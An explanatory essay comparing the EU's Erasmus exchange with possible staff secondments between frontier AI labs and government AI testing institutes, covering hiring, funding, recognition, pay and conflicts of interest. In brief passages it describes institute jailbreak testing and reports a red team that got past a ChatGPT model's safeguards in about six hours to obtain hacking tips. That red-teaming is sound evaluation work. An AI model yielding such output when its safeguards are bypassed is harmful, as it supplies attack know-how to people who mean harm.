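# Erasmus-style staff exchange between AI labs and government evaluators

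## How does Erasmus work, and what would it mean to copy it for AI safety researchers?

Erasmus is the European Union's programme for sending students and staff abroad temporarily to study, train or teach. A student typically spends a term or a year at a university in another country, gets a grant towards the extra cost, and counts the credits towards their degree at their home university. A similar scheme could move AI safety researchers between the companies that build the most capable AI models and the government bodies that test those models.

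Such a posting is usually called a secondment. An employer sends someone to work at another organisation for a time, keeps them on its own staff, and expects them back. An exchange is a scheme of secondments in both directions. The sending organisation is called the home, and the receiving one is called the host.

### Origins, size and who may take part

The *Council Decision of 15 June 1987* created ERASMUS, the European Community Action Scheme for the Mobility of University Students, after ten years of smaller pilot funding. It set aside 85 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro, for the first three years. The member states' ministers, meeting as the Council of the European Communities, wanted more students to spend part of their degree in another member state, and expected this to produce a pool of graduates who knew from experience how another country worked. From the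 beginning, the money also paid for lecturers to teach abroad and for administrators to visit partner universities and prepare joint programmes.

In the first year, 3,200 students from 11 countries took part, and by 2024 the total had passed 15 million people, according to the European Commission's *Marking 37 years of Erasmus+* (2024). The programme has been called Erasmus+ since 2014, and it now also serves school pupils, apprentices, youth groups and adult learners. *Crossing Borders, Finding Futures*, on the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, shows participation growing from 259,000 people in 2014 to 1,444,000 in 2024, with one deep dip in the pandemic year of 2020. In 2024 the programme had a budget of €4.7 billion and involved more than 85,600 organisations, according to the Commission's *Almost 1.5 million people went on an Erasmus+ mobility in 2024* (2025). The Commission's *Over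 €5.3 billion for wider opportunities under Erasmus+ 2027 call* announces a larger round for 2027, with an estimated 1.6 million participants. Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which was one of the original 11 countries, join in that round.

In 2023, 26% of the people who travelled were staff and 74% were learners, according to SwissCore's *Switzerland remains popular for EU students*. A university employee may go abroad to teach at a partner university, or to train at a university, company or other workplace, for instance by shadowing someone in a similar job. People who work in companies may also come to a university to teach. Staff visits last between 2 and 60 days under the current rules, according to the European Commission's *Mobility projects for higher education students and staff*. That is long enough to see how a team works but probably too short to do much of its work. Although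 AI researchers are employees, the student strand, with stays of up to a year, is the better model for a secondment of six months or more.

### One student's exchange, step by step

A physics student at Bologna who wants to spend the autumn at Uppsala depends on much that happens before she has heard of the exchange. Both universities hold the Erasmus Charter, a set of commitments signed by every participating university in the programme's member countries. It requires them to select candidates fairly, charge incoming exchange students no tuition, and recognise what their own students achieve abroad. Bologna and Uppsala have also signed an agreement to exchange students. The student cannot apply for a grant herself. Her university applies to the national agency that runs Erasmus in Italy for a block of money, then chooses whom to send.

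Once Bologna has picked her, she draws up a learning agreement that sets out what she will study in Sweden and how Bologna will credit it. She and both universities sign it.

Universities count study in credits under the European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System, or ECTS. The 1987 decision promoted it as a voluntary experiment, and most countries in the European Higher Education Area have since made it their national system. According to the European Commission's *European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS)*, a full year of study is 60 credits, a bachelor's degree 180 or 240, and a master's usually 90 or 120. Each credit represents normally 25 to 30 hours of work, including private study, and a set of learning outcomes, which are statements of what the student should know or be able to do at the end. An autumn worth 30 credits is therefore 750 to 900 hours of work, wherever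 the student spends it. How well the student did is recorded separately in grades, which are harder to convert from one country to another.

She receives her grant and leaves. The stay must last at least two months, or one academic term, and she may spend no more than twelve months abroad on Erasmus during her bachelor's degree. She takes her courses and exams at Uppsala, which then sends Bologna a transcript of records listing the courses she passed and the credits she earned.

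Bologna now has to enter the credits in her record and count them towards her degree. The draft of a new official guide to ECTS calls the first step transfer and the second recognition, according to *Review of the ECTS Users' Guide* (2025), a report for the Bologna Follow-up Group, which prepares the decisions of European higher education ministers. The difference matters because some students come home from short intensive programmes with credits that their degree has no room for. For ordinary exchanges, the review found that recognition runs smoothly once everyone has signed the learning agreement. But some home departments still want each foreign course to match the detailed content of one of their own, and students have to negotiate this before they leave. An employer that seconds a researcher would also have to decide whether to count the work done elsewhere, and the Erasmus experience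 suggests settling this in writing before departure.

In January the student goes back to Bologna to finish her degree, because only Bologna can award it. She has kept her place there throughout, since students must be enrolled in a degree to take part in a study exchange, and the period abroad has to form part of that degree. The 1987 decision doesn't require students to return to their own country or work there. A former Erasmus student may emigrate to Sweden the day after graduating, and some do move abroad later. A researcher with a job has nothing quite like an unfinished degree to return to.

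### Labs, public institutes and the work of an evaluator

The exchange would be between frontier developers, or labs, and public institutes. The labs are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general AI models, and the institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) announced the first of these institutes, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The United States announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the same month. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

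*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in October 2024. All three were technical government bodies whose work centred on safety testing, and none had regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office did similar testing but was also a regulator with authority over the whole European market.

An institute's evaluator tries to find out what a model can do that might cause serious harm, and how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator first needs access to the model, which in Britain initially depended on pledges by the companies. The evaluator then gives the model tasks designed to test a particular ability. According to Araujo and colleagues, the UK institute's early tests examined whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone might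 misuse, or carry out long sequences of actions on their own in ways people would struggle to control. Evaluators also tried to bypass the models' safeguards with prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. The institute published Inspect, its software framework for testing, so that others could run evaluations with it.

The results inform the government and the company but are not a licence. When the UK government founded the institute, it said the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It said it wanted a public body because most tests of the leading models were taking place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results.

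Each side therefore has knowledge the other lacks. Lab staff know how their models are trained and the results of the company's own tests. Institute staff can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyber threats, which is why the UK government argued that only governments can run some national security evaluations. The institute's founding paper mentioned secondments from companies as a way to keep its expertise current, and thanked companies and civil society groups that had expressed an interest in lending people.

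### The same steps for a researcher

Suppose a public institute wants to host a safeguards researcher from a lab for nine months. The two organisations first sign a general agreement on who pays, who owns the work and what each side must keep confidential. This corresponds to the agreement between Bologna and Uppsala. A second document, specific to the researcher's posting, describes the project, lists the systems and data she may use, and records how the lab will treat the nine months when it next considers her for promotion. This last item is the closest equivalent to credit recognition, in which the home university accepts work done elsewhere.

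A lab researcher on exchange at a government institute keeps her salary and has her moving costs covered. She joins a team that tests safeguards. She knows which weaknesses developers worry about and can tell her colleagues when a test measures something trivial. Eventually the institute receives a model from her employer and has to decide whether she may work on it, or even see the results. It faces a similar decision when it receives a competitor's model. At the end of the exchange, the institute writes an account of what she did, as far as secrecy permits, and she returns to her old team with a better idea of what government testers look for and why.

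An evaluator sent from the institute to the lab would keep his government post and salary. The lab would give him a desk, an account on its internal systems and a project, perhaps on a model that will not be public for months. He would see things no outside test would show him, such as which internal results people argue over and how the company weighs a safety finding against a launch date. After nine months he would return to the institute, where he might soon have to evaluate a model built by people he worked with, or he might leave the institute for a job at the lab.

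Erasmus's higher education strand requires a university as sender or receiver, so a company cannot use it to send an engineer to a government agency. The closest option it allows is a traineeship for a doctoral student, who may spend 2 to 12 months at a company, laboratory or public body abroad while enrolled at a university. For lab and institute employees, the comparison is an analogy, and how far it holds depends on whether their exchanges meet conditions that Erasmus exchanges already meet.

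### What Erasmus takes for granted

**In Erasmus, the host does not oversee the home institution.** Bologna and Uppsala are peers. Neither examines the other's products or advises a government on their dangers, so it does no harm if a student comes home fond of her hosts. A public institute's job is to examine what the labs make, so an exchange between them creates a conflict of interest. The institute's lack of regulatory power reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because its findings can still embarrass a company or prompt a government to act. Even without any formal exchange, the institutes have drawn criticism that their close relations with industry might affect their impartiality, as Araujo and colleagues reported. The conflict would be sharper in the EU, where the AI Office regulates as well as tests.

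**Most of the knowledge shared through Erasmus is open.** Universities publish their course catalogues, students may repeat at home anything they heard in a lecture, and spreading knowledge was one of the programme's aims. In AI, the most useful things a researcher could learn at a lab are often trade secrets, and a government institute holds state secrets and confidential findings about several competing companies. An Erasmus learning agreement lists what the student will learn. An agreement for an AI secondment would also need to list what the researcher must not learn or must not take home, and the second restriction would be hard to enforce for ideas the researcher remembers.

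**Pay is not the main attraction of Erasmus.** The Council of the European Communities meant the original grants to cover travel, language preparation and the higher cost of living abroad, and students kept any maintenance grant they had at home. Host universities were not trying to hire the students, whereas a lab is always hiring and may well be able to offer an evaluator more than a government salary scale permits. A posting to a lab can therefore become a long job interview, whatever the two employers intended.

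**Many institutions take part.** Erasmus has tens of thousands of organisations, so a student whom one university turns down can try another, and no single partnership matters much. A shared credit system such as ECTS is also worth maintaining when so many people use it. Araujo and colleagues counted only seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something like one in October 2024. The American institute then had about a dozen staff, so lending two of them to a lab would have removed about a sixth of its workforce. There are also few frontier developers, and they compete with each other. With so few parties, every agreement would have to be negotiated separately, and an institute that offended one lab could lose much of the exchange and its access to that lab's models.

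## What staff movement already takes place between AI labs and public institutes?

Nearly everyone who moves between AI labs and public institutes does so by changing jobs. They resign from one to join the other, and their old employer doesn't keep a place for them. Secondments are common in other parts of the British government, but there seems to be no public case of a frontier developer lending an employee to AISI.

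| Type of move | How it works | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire | The person resigns and joins the other side | The first director of the US institute later joined Anthropic |
| Fixed-term hire | The person joins a government body for a set period, with no job held open elsewhere | AISI made at least 15 senior appointments of this kind in 2025 |
| Secondment | The home employer keeps the person on its staff | Universities and companies lend people to the UK's science department, but there is no known loan from a lab to AISI |
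| Company-funded fellowship | A company pays for specialists to work in government | Meta has funded one in the UK |
| Exchange between governments | Public institutes in two countries lend each other staff | Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to explore this |

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart appears to publish how many staff have joined it from labs or left for them. The evidence is scattered across official biographies, recruitment records and news reports.

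### Former lab staff at the British institute

Former lab employees hold several of AISI's most senior posts. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and is now also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other leaders have different backgrounds, such as the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff.

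Hiring people like Leung and Irving gives the institute some of what an exchange would provide, since they know from experience how a lab works. But that knowledge goes out of date, because someone who left a lab three years ago has never seen how it trains its current models or who now settles arguments about a launch. A series of nine-month secondments could keep the institute's knowledge up to date, which a single hire can't do.

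AISI also attracts people who might otherwise have gone to a lab. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, turned down the option of a tech job in San Francisco to work there. He leads a red team, a group that simulates attacks on AI systems. The team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. It tells companies what it finds, and they try to fix the problem and report back. AISI and the companies therefore already share some knowledge without staff moving between them, though it concerns particular weaknesses more than how a company makes decisions.

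### How AISI hires at speed

The British civil service normally has to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. This was a problem for AISI because AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute raised the issue with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment and can legally exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued that the institute had an urgent task and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

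The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a "class approval". A department usually needs the Commission's permission for each of the most senior exempt appointments. Under a class approval, the Commission instead sets conditions in advance on the kinds of role and how AISI assesses candidates. AISI can then appoint people without asking each time, provided it gives them several technical and behavioural interviews and regularly reports whom it has appointed. The Commission first limited the approval to a small number of posts, later raised the limit, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

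This is the Commission's account of its own scheme, and it contains no figures for how many people AISI hired or how much time it saved. The Commission does name the most senior appointees in *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which lists 15 people at AISI, with notification dates from April to October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several software and research engineers. Pay Band 2 is director level in the civil service, but people can also be listed because of their salary, which probably explains why the list includes engineers.

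All 15 have temporary appointments approved for 24 months. One, Shahar Avin, previously researched catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge and was appointed to work on societal resilience at AISI. The Commission doesn't give previous employers, so the list can't be used to count recruits from labs.

A 24-month appointment resembles a secondment in length but lacks its most important feature, a university or company that will take the person back. Any of the 15 appointees who don't win a permanent post or an extension will be looking for work in 2027. The labs will be obvious employers for many of them, because they will have recent experience of testing advanced models and of the institute's methods.

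### Secondments from outside the labs

British recruitment records list secondments separately from temporary appointments because each has its own exemption from open competition. The Commission's 2025 list contains 18 secondments, none of them to AISI. In twelve of them, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) hosted lawyers from private firms for five to eight months. The CMA investigates mergers and enforces consumer law, and companies hire law firms to represent them in such cases. The government is therefore already willing to host people whose home employers have an interest in how an overseer works. A lab would be a harder case, though, because the institute tests the lab itself, whereas the CMA investigates the law firms' clients.

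Earlier records show the same pattern. DSIT made 16 exempt appointments in July and August 2024, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The department said many of its recent exemptions were for technical staff on short-term appointments at the institute. A second *Response*, covering 4 July to 19 August 2024, lists individual job titles. It marks a policy manager for AI as a secondee but does not mark a technical recruit to the institute as one.

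A lab could have lent AISI someone who isn't on the 2025 list, which leaves out junior staff and people whose names are confidential, and covers only appointments made under group approvals. Still, there is little sign that companies acted on the interest they expressed in 2023 in lending people.

DSIT has its own secondment scheme, the Expert Exchange. According to DSIT, it began in 2023 and brought in scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to nine months. The trade publication TechInformed reported at the time that officials were considering whether civil servants could also go to universities and companies. The scheme's 2026/27 fellowship only brings outsiders into government, so by the definition used here it is a secondment programme and not an exchange.

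The fellowship is part-time and lasts 12 months. The DSIT brochure for applicants advertises 33 placements, eight of them in AI. Fellows remain employees of their home organisation, which recovers the cost of their time up to civil service pay levels. They must follow the Civil Service Code while in government. Applicants need a UK employer and a link with one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society or the trade association techUK. These conditions do not rule out employees of a frontier developer with a London office.

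AISI hosts none of the eight AI placements. The one closest to its work is for a "Frontier AI Fellow" in the Government Office for Science, who will advise on what new models can do and support preparedness work that AISI leads. An earlier fellow did work at AISI on secondment, but from a university rather than a lab. Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth joined a DSIT team that analysed AI risks, and moved to AISI when the department reorganised. She worked part-time on methods for measuring harm from AI, among other projects.

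The part-time format may also explain why the scheme suits academics better than lab researchers. Keri Wong of University College London, who worked on a government study of childhood, enjoyed having "one foot in academia and one in government". The arrangement would be more awkward for a safeguards researcher from a lab, who might examine a competitor's unreleased model one day and work on a rival product at her own company the next. A full-time posting would at least separate the two jobs in time.

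Companies can also pay for people to work in government without lending their own staff. In July 2025 the UK government announced a fellowship funded by a $1 million grant from Meta, which develops AI models, to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The fellowship places specialists in government for a year to build open-source tools. It brings in skills and gives Meta some goodwill, but it was not designed to teach either side how the other tests models.

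### Leaving government for industry

Moves out of government are harder to trace. Senior British civil servants must seek advice before they take certain outside jobs, and departments publish the results. DSIT (2026) lists four people who left between January and March 2026. None came from AISI or went to a lab. The nearest to the field was Liam Wilkinson, the department's head of AI incubation, who became an AI engineer at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation.

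All four started their new jobs within three weeks of leaving. The department allowed the moves on condition that they did not use privileged information or lobby the government for their new employers, in most cases for a year. Four people in one quarter are too few to establish a pattern, and a departing AISI engineer may be too junior to appear in such a list.

The best-known move from an institute to a lab is that of Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, who left the government in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The following year, someone tried to move from a lab to an institute.

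### The Collin Burns case

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI, as the American institute was then called. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. Within days he no longer had the job, and accounts differ on how and why.

A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The official gave no reason for the change. By the official account, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

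MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* also attributes his removal to his ties with the company, and reports that he held the job for four days.

The two versions are compatible, since an official who had removed someone over a past employer might well describe it as a change of direction. The reported version explains more, particularly the speed. But it comes from unnamed sources, and later articles may repeat the Post's account rather than independently confirm it.

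Burns's last employer was also in an open dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a risk to the defence supply chain. A researcher from another lab might have had no trouble. Two years earlier, under President Biden, the Commerce Department had appointed Paul Christiano, who once led a safety research team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at the same institute. In Britain, Leung and Irving have risen to the top of AISI with similar backgrounds. The case suggests that governments may judge a person by their company's current standing with the people in power, which can change quickly within a career. It doesn't show that governments distrust everyone who has worked at a lab.

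That is a discouraging precedent for secondments. Burns was joining the government as its own employee, while a secondee would still be on the lab's payroll and would expect to go back, so anyone worried about loyalty would have a better reason to object. But a secondee would probably be testing models, a much less prominent role than directing the centre, and would still have a job if the posting fell through.

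If the reported account is right, the White House objected after the Commerce Department had made its choice. To avoid this, an American host would need the equivalent of a signed learning agreement from everyone able to veto the posting, including people far above the team the researcher would join.

### New leaders and another new name

Fall resigned in July 2026, after three months. Arvind Raman, the new director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, also became the centre's acting head. A Commerce Department official told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in its April statement to Mitchell, which presented him as the next director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent leader in early November,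 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

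An exchange needs people at the host who will stay long enough to honour what they agreed, though changes of name do little harm. A lab that negotiated a posting with Burns in April 2026 would have had to deal with Fall by May and Raman by August. It would also have reason to ask who would see its employee's work. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

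The centre is certainly short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has lost staff. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre exists to test, has urged policymakers to give it more funding and support. The centre would be tempted to borrow a researcher whose salary someone else pays, but would find it much harder to justify lending one of its few remaining experts to a lab.

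### Exchanges between governments

Two public institutes can lend each other staff with fewer conflicts of interest than an institute and a lab can. Britain's AISI doesn't test anything its American counterpart makes, and neither is likely to hire away the other's staff by offering a much larger salary. In this respect they are more like two universities in an Erasmus exchange. They hold state secrets, but Britain and the United States have long experience of sharing those.

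In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum on testing advanced models together, in which their institutes agreed to explore exchanging staff. Neither government appears to have announced a posting under it since. The American institute had few people to spare, and its repeated changes of leadership probably made planning harder. Britain has continued to seek partners elsewhere, and AISI published a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI safety and security in June 2026.

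An evaluator who spent six months at another country's institute could learn how it designs tests, compare results on the same model and bring back better methods. But she would still see the labs from outside, because both institutes' knowledge of a company's unreleased models would depend on what the company chose to show them.

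## Who pays for a posting, and does it count at home?

A posting costs money and takes people away from the place where they earn a degree or a promotion. Erasmus offers a grant towards the costs and credit recognition towards the degree. Neither works perfectly, even between universities that have exchanged students for decades. For AI researchers the sums are much larger, and who pays also affects whether outsiders will trust their work.

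### What an Erasmus grant covers

The European Commission sorts countries into three groups by living costs, and each national agency sets its own monthly grant rates within limits. A student who moves between two countries in the same group gets between €292 and €606 a month. The range is €348 to €674 for a move to a more expensive group and €225 to €550 for a move to a cheaper one. Italy and Sweden are both in the most expensive group, so the physics student from Bologna would get the same-group rate in Uppsala. She would get €250 more if she counted as a student with fewer opportunities, for instance because of a disability. Students who do a traineeship get an extra €150.

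Erasmus+ students going to the same country can receive very different grants. A Dutch student in Sweden gets €390 a month under Erasmus+'s *Annex 3 Applicable Rates* (2026), while Warsaw University of Technology's *Grant rate* gives students going there €670 a month. The gap is partly deliberate, because Poland is in the group of countries with the lowest living costs and its students face a bigger rise in costs when they move.

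University staff get much more than students. A lecturer visiting Sweden receives between €96 and €190 a day for the first two weeks, then 70% of that rate up to day 60. At the top rate, a lecturer would receive €8,778 for a 60-day visit, on top of their normal salary. A student spending two months there could get at most €1,348, before any top-ups.

In a 2023 survey by the student-run Erasmus Student Network, 36% of students said their exchange grant did not cover their living costs. For 63%, the money arrived after they had left home, so they needed savings to pay a deposit and the first month's rent. Przybyłek's *Understanding Mobility* gives early results from the network's next survey, in which 27% reported too little money for living costs and 16% reported late payment. A grant can arrive after departure without being late, so the two payment figures don't show that universities now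 pay sooner.

### Who can afford to go

Money also affects who applies. Kopsaj and Biscaia report in *Piloting a more inclusive Erasmus+ grant* that nearly 90% of national student unions name it as a barrier to studying abroad. Germany's academic exchange service, DAAD, surveyed almost 7,000 Erasmus participants with fewer opportunities, a group that includes students with children, students with jobs and those whose parents did not go to university. ACA's *Erasmus+ top-ups widen access to international mobility in Germany* reports that more than 60% said they could not have gone without the additional support. Almost 70% said the grant and top-up covered most of their costs.

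These are people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done, and the survey didn't reach anyone who stayed at home. But the programme-wide figures are consistent with them. People with fewer opportunities made up around 10% of participants in 2014–2020 and 15% in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the 2021-2027 Erasmus+ programme* (2025). The earlier programme had no common definition of the group, so some of the increase may come from better counting. The evaluation also found that lack of money is seldom the only obstacle and usually combines with others, such as poor health or discrimination.

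Kopsaj and Biscaia describe an alternative way of calculating grants, which a partnership of European universities and student groups developed. Every student would get the same base amount, plus the difference in living costs if the host city is more expensive than the home city:

monthly grant = base + max(0, B − A)

A is the monthly cost of living in the home city and B is the cost in the host city. For a trial with students going to Spain, the researchers kept the ordinary Erasmus grant as the base and added from €100 for the cheapest city to €300 for the most expensive. They gave extra weight to housing because students spend a larger share of their money on rent than most people do.

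The formula would suit AI researchers quite well. An AISI evaluator posted to San Francisco would get the base and the difference in costs, while someone going the other way would get only the base if London were cheaper. The grant would pay for a second flat and a few flights home. It would not address the gap between government and lab salaries, a problem Erasmus doesn't have because neither university pays students a salary.

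If the scheme covers only a single person's rent, it will mostly attract junior staff. A 25-year-old with no children can move to another continent for nine months fairly easily, but a colleague with a mortgage, a working partner and two children at school would need far more help. That colleague may also be the one with enough experience to be useful to the host.

### How often credits count

Under the Erasmus Charter, universities should recognise credits earned abroad automatically and in full. In a 2025 DAAD survey that Maschuw (2026) presented to European recognition officials, 78% of 5,651 students said their university had recognised all the credits in their final learning agreement, while 21% reported partial recognition and 1% none. Some of the 21% may have failed a course, but others presumably lost credits that their university had agreed to count.

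*Report on the Current State of Automatic Credit Recognition* (Frank, Gaál and Gilián, 2025) brought together the main European figures. The European Commission put the recognition rate for Erasmus study periods at 82% for 2014–2020, and its annual report for 2023 gave 86% for participants more generally. The Erasmus Student Network's *Key Findings* for 2009 put full recognition at 66% among students with a valid learning agreement, and its *Key Findings* for 2010 put it at 73%. The long-term trend is probably upwards, though these surveys asked different groups of students and the 2025 figures come from Germany alone.

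For most students the loss is small. Students in the network's 2023 survey passed an average of 30 credits abroad and had 28 or 29 recognised. An average loss of one credit could mean that a fifth of students each lost a five-credit course and the rest lost nothing. But 2.6% said their university had recognised none of their credits, which could delay them by a whole term. Among students who had to go through a recognition procedure, 44% got a decision immediately and almost 9% waited more than three months.

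Universities see recognition as less of a problem than students do. The European University Association asked 489 institutions, and only 6% thought recognition problems affected more than a tenth of their exchange students. About a quarter had no data, which may explain some of the disagreement, since a student who quietly retakes an exam may not show up in any statistics.

### Why recognition fails

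Students sometimes lose credits because the two universities' systems differ. If a course is worth 7.5 credits at the host university but its nearest equivalent at home is worth 5, the student loses 2.5. Some universities cap the credits a student can bring back from one term, or refuse to count language courses. Credits are particularly hard to transfer in law, medicine and engineering, because these degrees have a fixed structure and national law sometimes sets their content.

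Other failures begin after the student has left. According to Frank and colleagues, students in the 2023 survey planned to take about 32 credits but had to change an average of 20 of them after arriving, because of problems such as cancelled courses and clashing timetables. By then, most of the signed agreement was out of date. Students often didn't know who had to approve the changes, and some swapped courses informally and had trouble when they got home.

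The people who approve the plan may also be different from those who judge the result. In 2009 only 45% of students dealt with exactly the same people before and after their exchange, and over a quarter dealt with completely different people. In focus groups for the 2025 report, students described professors who distrusted the host university and disregarded courses that someone else had already approved. Some students had to repay part of their grant because they came home with too few recognised credits.

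A learning agreement gives students little protection in such cases. The European University Foundation, a network of universities, argued in 2019 that universities could break these agreements because nobody could enforce them. It proposed that each agreement separate the credits that will definitely count towards the degree from any extra ones.

Some universities have simpler ways to recognise study abroad. Ghent University compares the whole set of courses taken abroad with the set it replaces, and accepts a shortfall of up to two credits. Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest must recognise a course if at least 75% of the content overlaps with its own course, and keeps a database of earlier decisions. Ghent's method would work better for a seconded researcher, because no project at a government institute will match her usual work task by task, but her employer can judge whether she spent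 nine months on work of similar difficulty.

A lab employee posted to a government institute would probably have to change her plans as often as Erasmus students do. A lab may delay the model she was going to test, or a new kind of cyberattack may occupy the institute's staff for the autumn. Her agreement should therefore name one person at each organisation who can approve a new project, and say that her lab will count it the same as the original. The agreement should also bind whoever manages her team when she returns, since the manager who signed it may have left.

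### The pay gap

AISI pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like. The allowance lets the institute pay more than normal civil service rates. According to AISI's *Careers*, the institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, or about £17,400 a year on a base of £60,000. The contribution doesn't apply to the allowance, so for a specialist who gets half her pay that way, it is about 14.5% of total pay. AISI warns that benefits may differ for people on secondment.

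AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. In the United States, the standard federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year, though agencies could pay some specialists more. Anthropic was then advertising research engineering jobs in San Francisco with salaries starting at just over $300,000, plus shares. The top of AISI's range, about $190,000, was less than two-thirds of that starting salary. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the gap between AISI and a lab in London would be smaller.

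Shares can widen the gap much further, since a government institute has nothing comparable to offer, but their value is harder to state. A lab usually grants an employee shares or similar rights that vest, meaning they become hers in stages over several years. They may end up worth more than her salary if the company grows quickly, or may be worth nothing if it fails.

The pay gap causes a different problem in each direction. Lab researchers won't usually accept a pay cut of more than half for nine months, so somebody has to make up the difference. Evaluators posted to a lab keep their government salaries, but they work beside people who earn two or three times as much for similar work, and they learn what they could earn there.

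### Three ways to pay

Suppose a lab researcher earns £300,000 a year and the institute would pay £120,000 for the same job. Over a nine-month posting, her lab salary comes to £225,000, while a civil service salary would come to £90,000. The organisations have to decide who pays the £90,000 and who pays the remaining £135,000.

| Who pays | Lab researcher at an institute | Evaluator at a lab |
|---|---|---|
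| Home employer | The lab pays £225,000, and the institute gets a free expert from a company it tests | The institute pays his usual salary and has to do without him |
| Host reimburses home | The institute pays £90,000, and the lab still covers the rest | A company pays money to the body that tests its models |
| Third party | A neutral funder covers some or all of the cost | A neutral funder could pay for his temporary replacement |

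If the lab pays for everything, a poor institute gets help it could not otherwise afford. The institute may then hesitate to annoy the lab, particularly if it hopes for another researcher next year. The researcher also knows that her bonus and next promotion depend on the lab. Even if she is scrupulous, critics can easily dismiss a favourable test result she worked on.

If the institute reimbursed the lab, as in Britain's Expert Exchange, the lab's cost would fall from £225,000 to £135,000, and the institute would owe it less of a favour. But the lab would still cover most of the researcher's pay.

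The same method is a bad idea for evaluators posted to labs. If a lab reimburses the institute for an evaluator's salary, the institute gains income that depends on the goodwill of a company it tests. Ten such postings at £90,000 each would bring in £900,000, and an institute with a tight budget might soon rely on it. Public money should pay for these postings, even though it seems odd for taxpayers to give a rich company free staff.

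The EU pays for Erasmus grants, so neither the home university nor the host gains power over the other by funding the exchange. A research council or charitable foundation could fund exchanges for AI researchers. The funder has to be independent of the labs, so a company could not pay for specialists who will test its own products. Meta's funding of the fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute is less of a problem, because those fellows build open-source tools. A foundation's independence would also need checking if its donors own shares in a lab.

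Erasmus also has "zero-grant" participants, who receive no EU money but otherwise have the same status as funded ones. A well-paid lab researcher could take part on similar terms. She might care more about being able to return to her old job than about receiving an allowance.

### Shares held during a posting

None of these payment methods removes the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares. A researcher with $400,000 of shares in her lab would lose $40,000 if the institute found a serious weakness in the lab's new model and the shares fell by 10%. A bad result for a competitor might make her richer, so she would have a financial interest in almost every frontier model the institute tests.

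Selling the shares would solve this, but employees of a private company may be able to sell only at certain times or with its permission. A blind trust, in which an independent manager controls someone's investments without telling them what the trust holds, doesn't help much when the person knows what went in. The institute could safely keep her away from frontier models and let her work on testing software or methods, but that would waste much of what she knows.

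Unvested shares complicate this further. If another $400,000 of shares is due to vest evenly over four years, $75,000 would vest during a nine-month posting. If vesting continues while she is away, her stake in the lab grows while she works for the government. If the lab pauses vesting, she loses the $75,000 or gets it later. A third party could pay her a fixed sum in cash for the lost shares. This would be expensive, but the payment wouldn't rise if the lab did well during those months, though she would still have the shares she already owned.

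US federal conflict-of-interest law generally makes it a crime for government employees to work on a specific matter that affects their own finances or those of an outside employer, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. If those rules covered a secondee from a lab, she would normally have to stay out of any test that could affect the lab's finances, even if she owned no shares in it.

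### Why the main American scheme excludes companies

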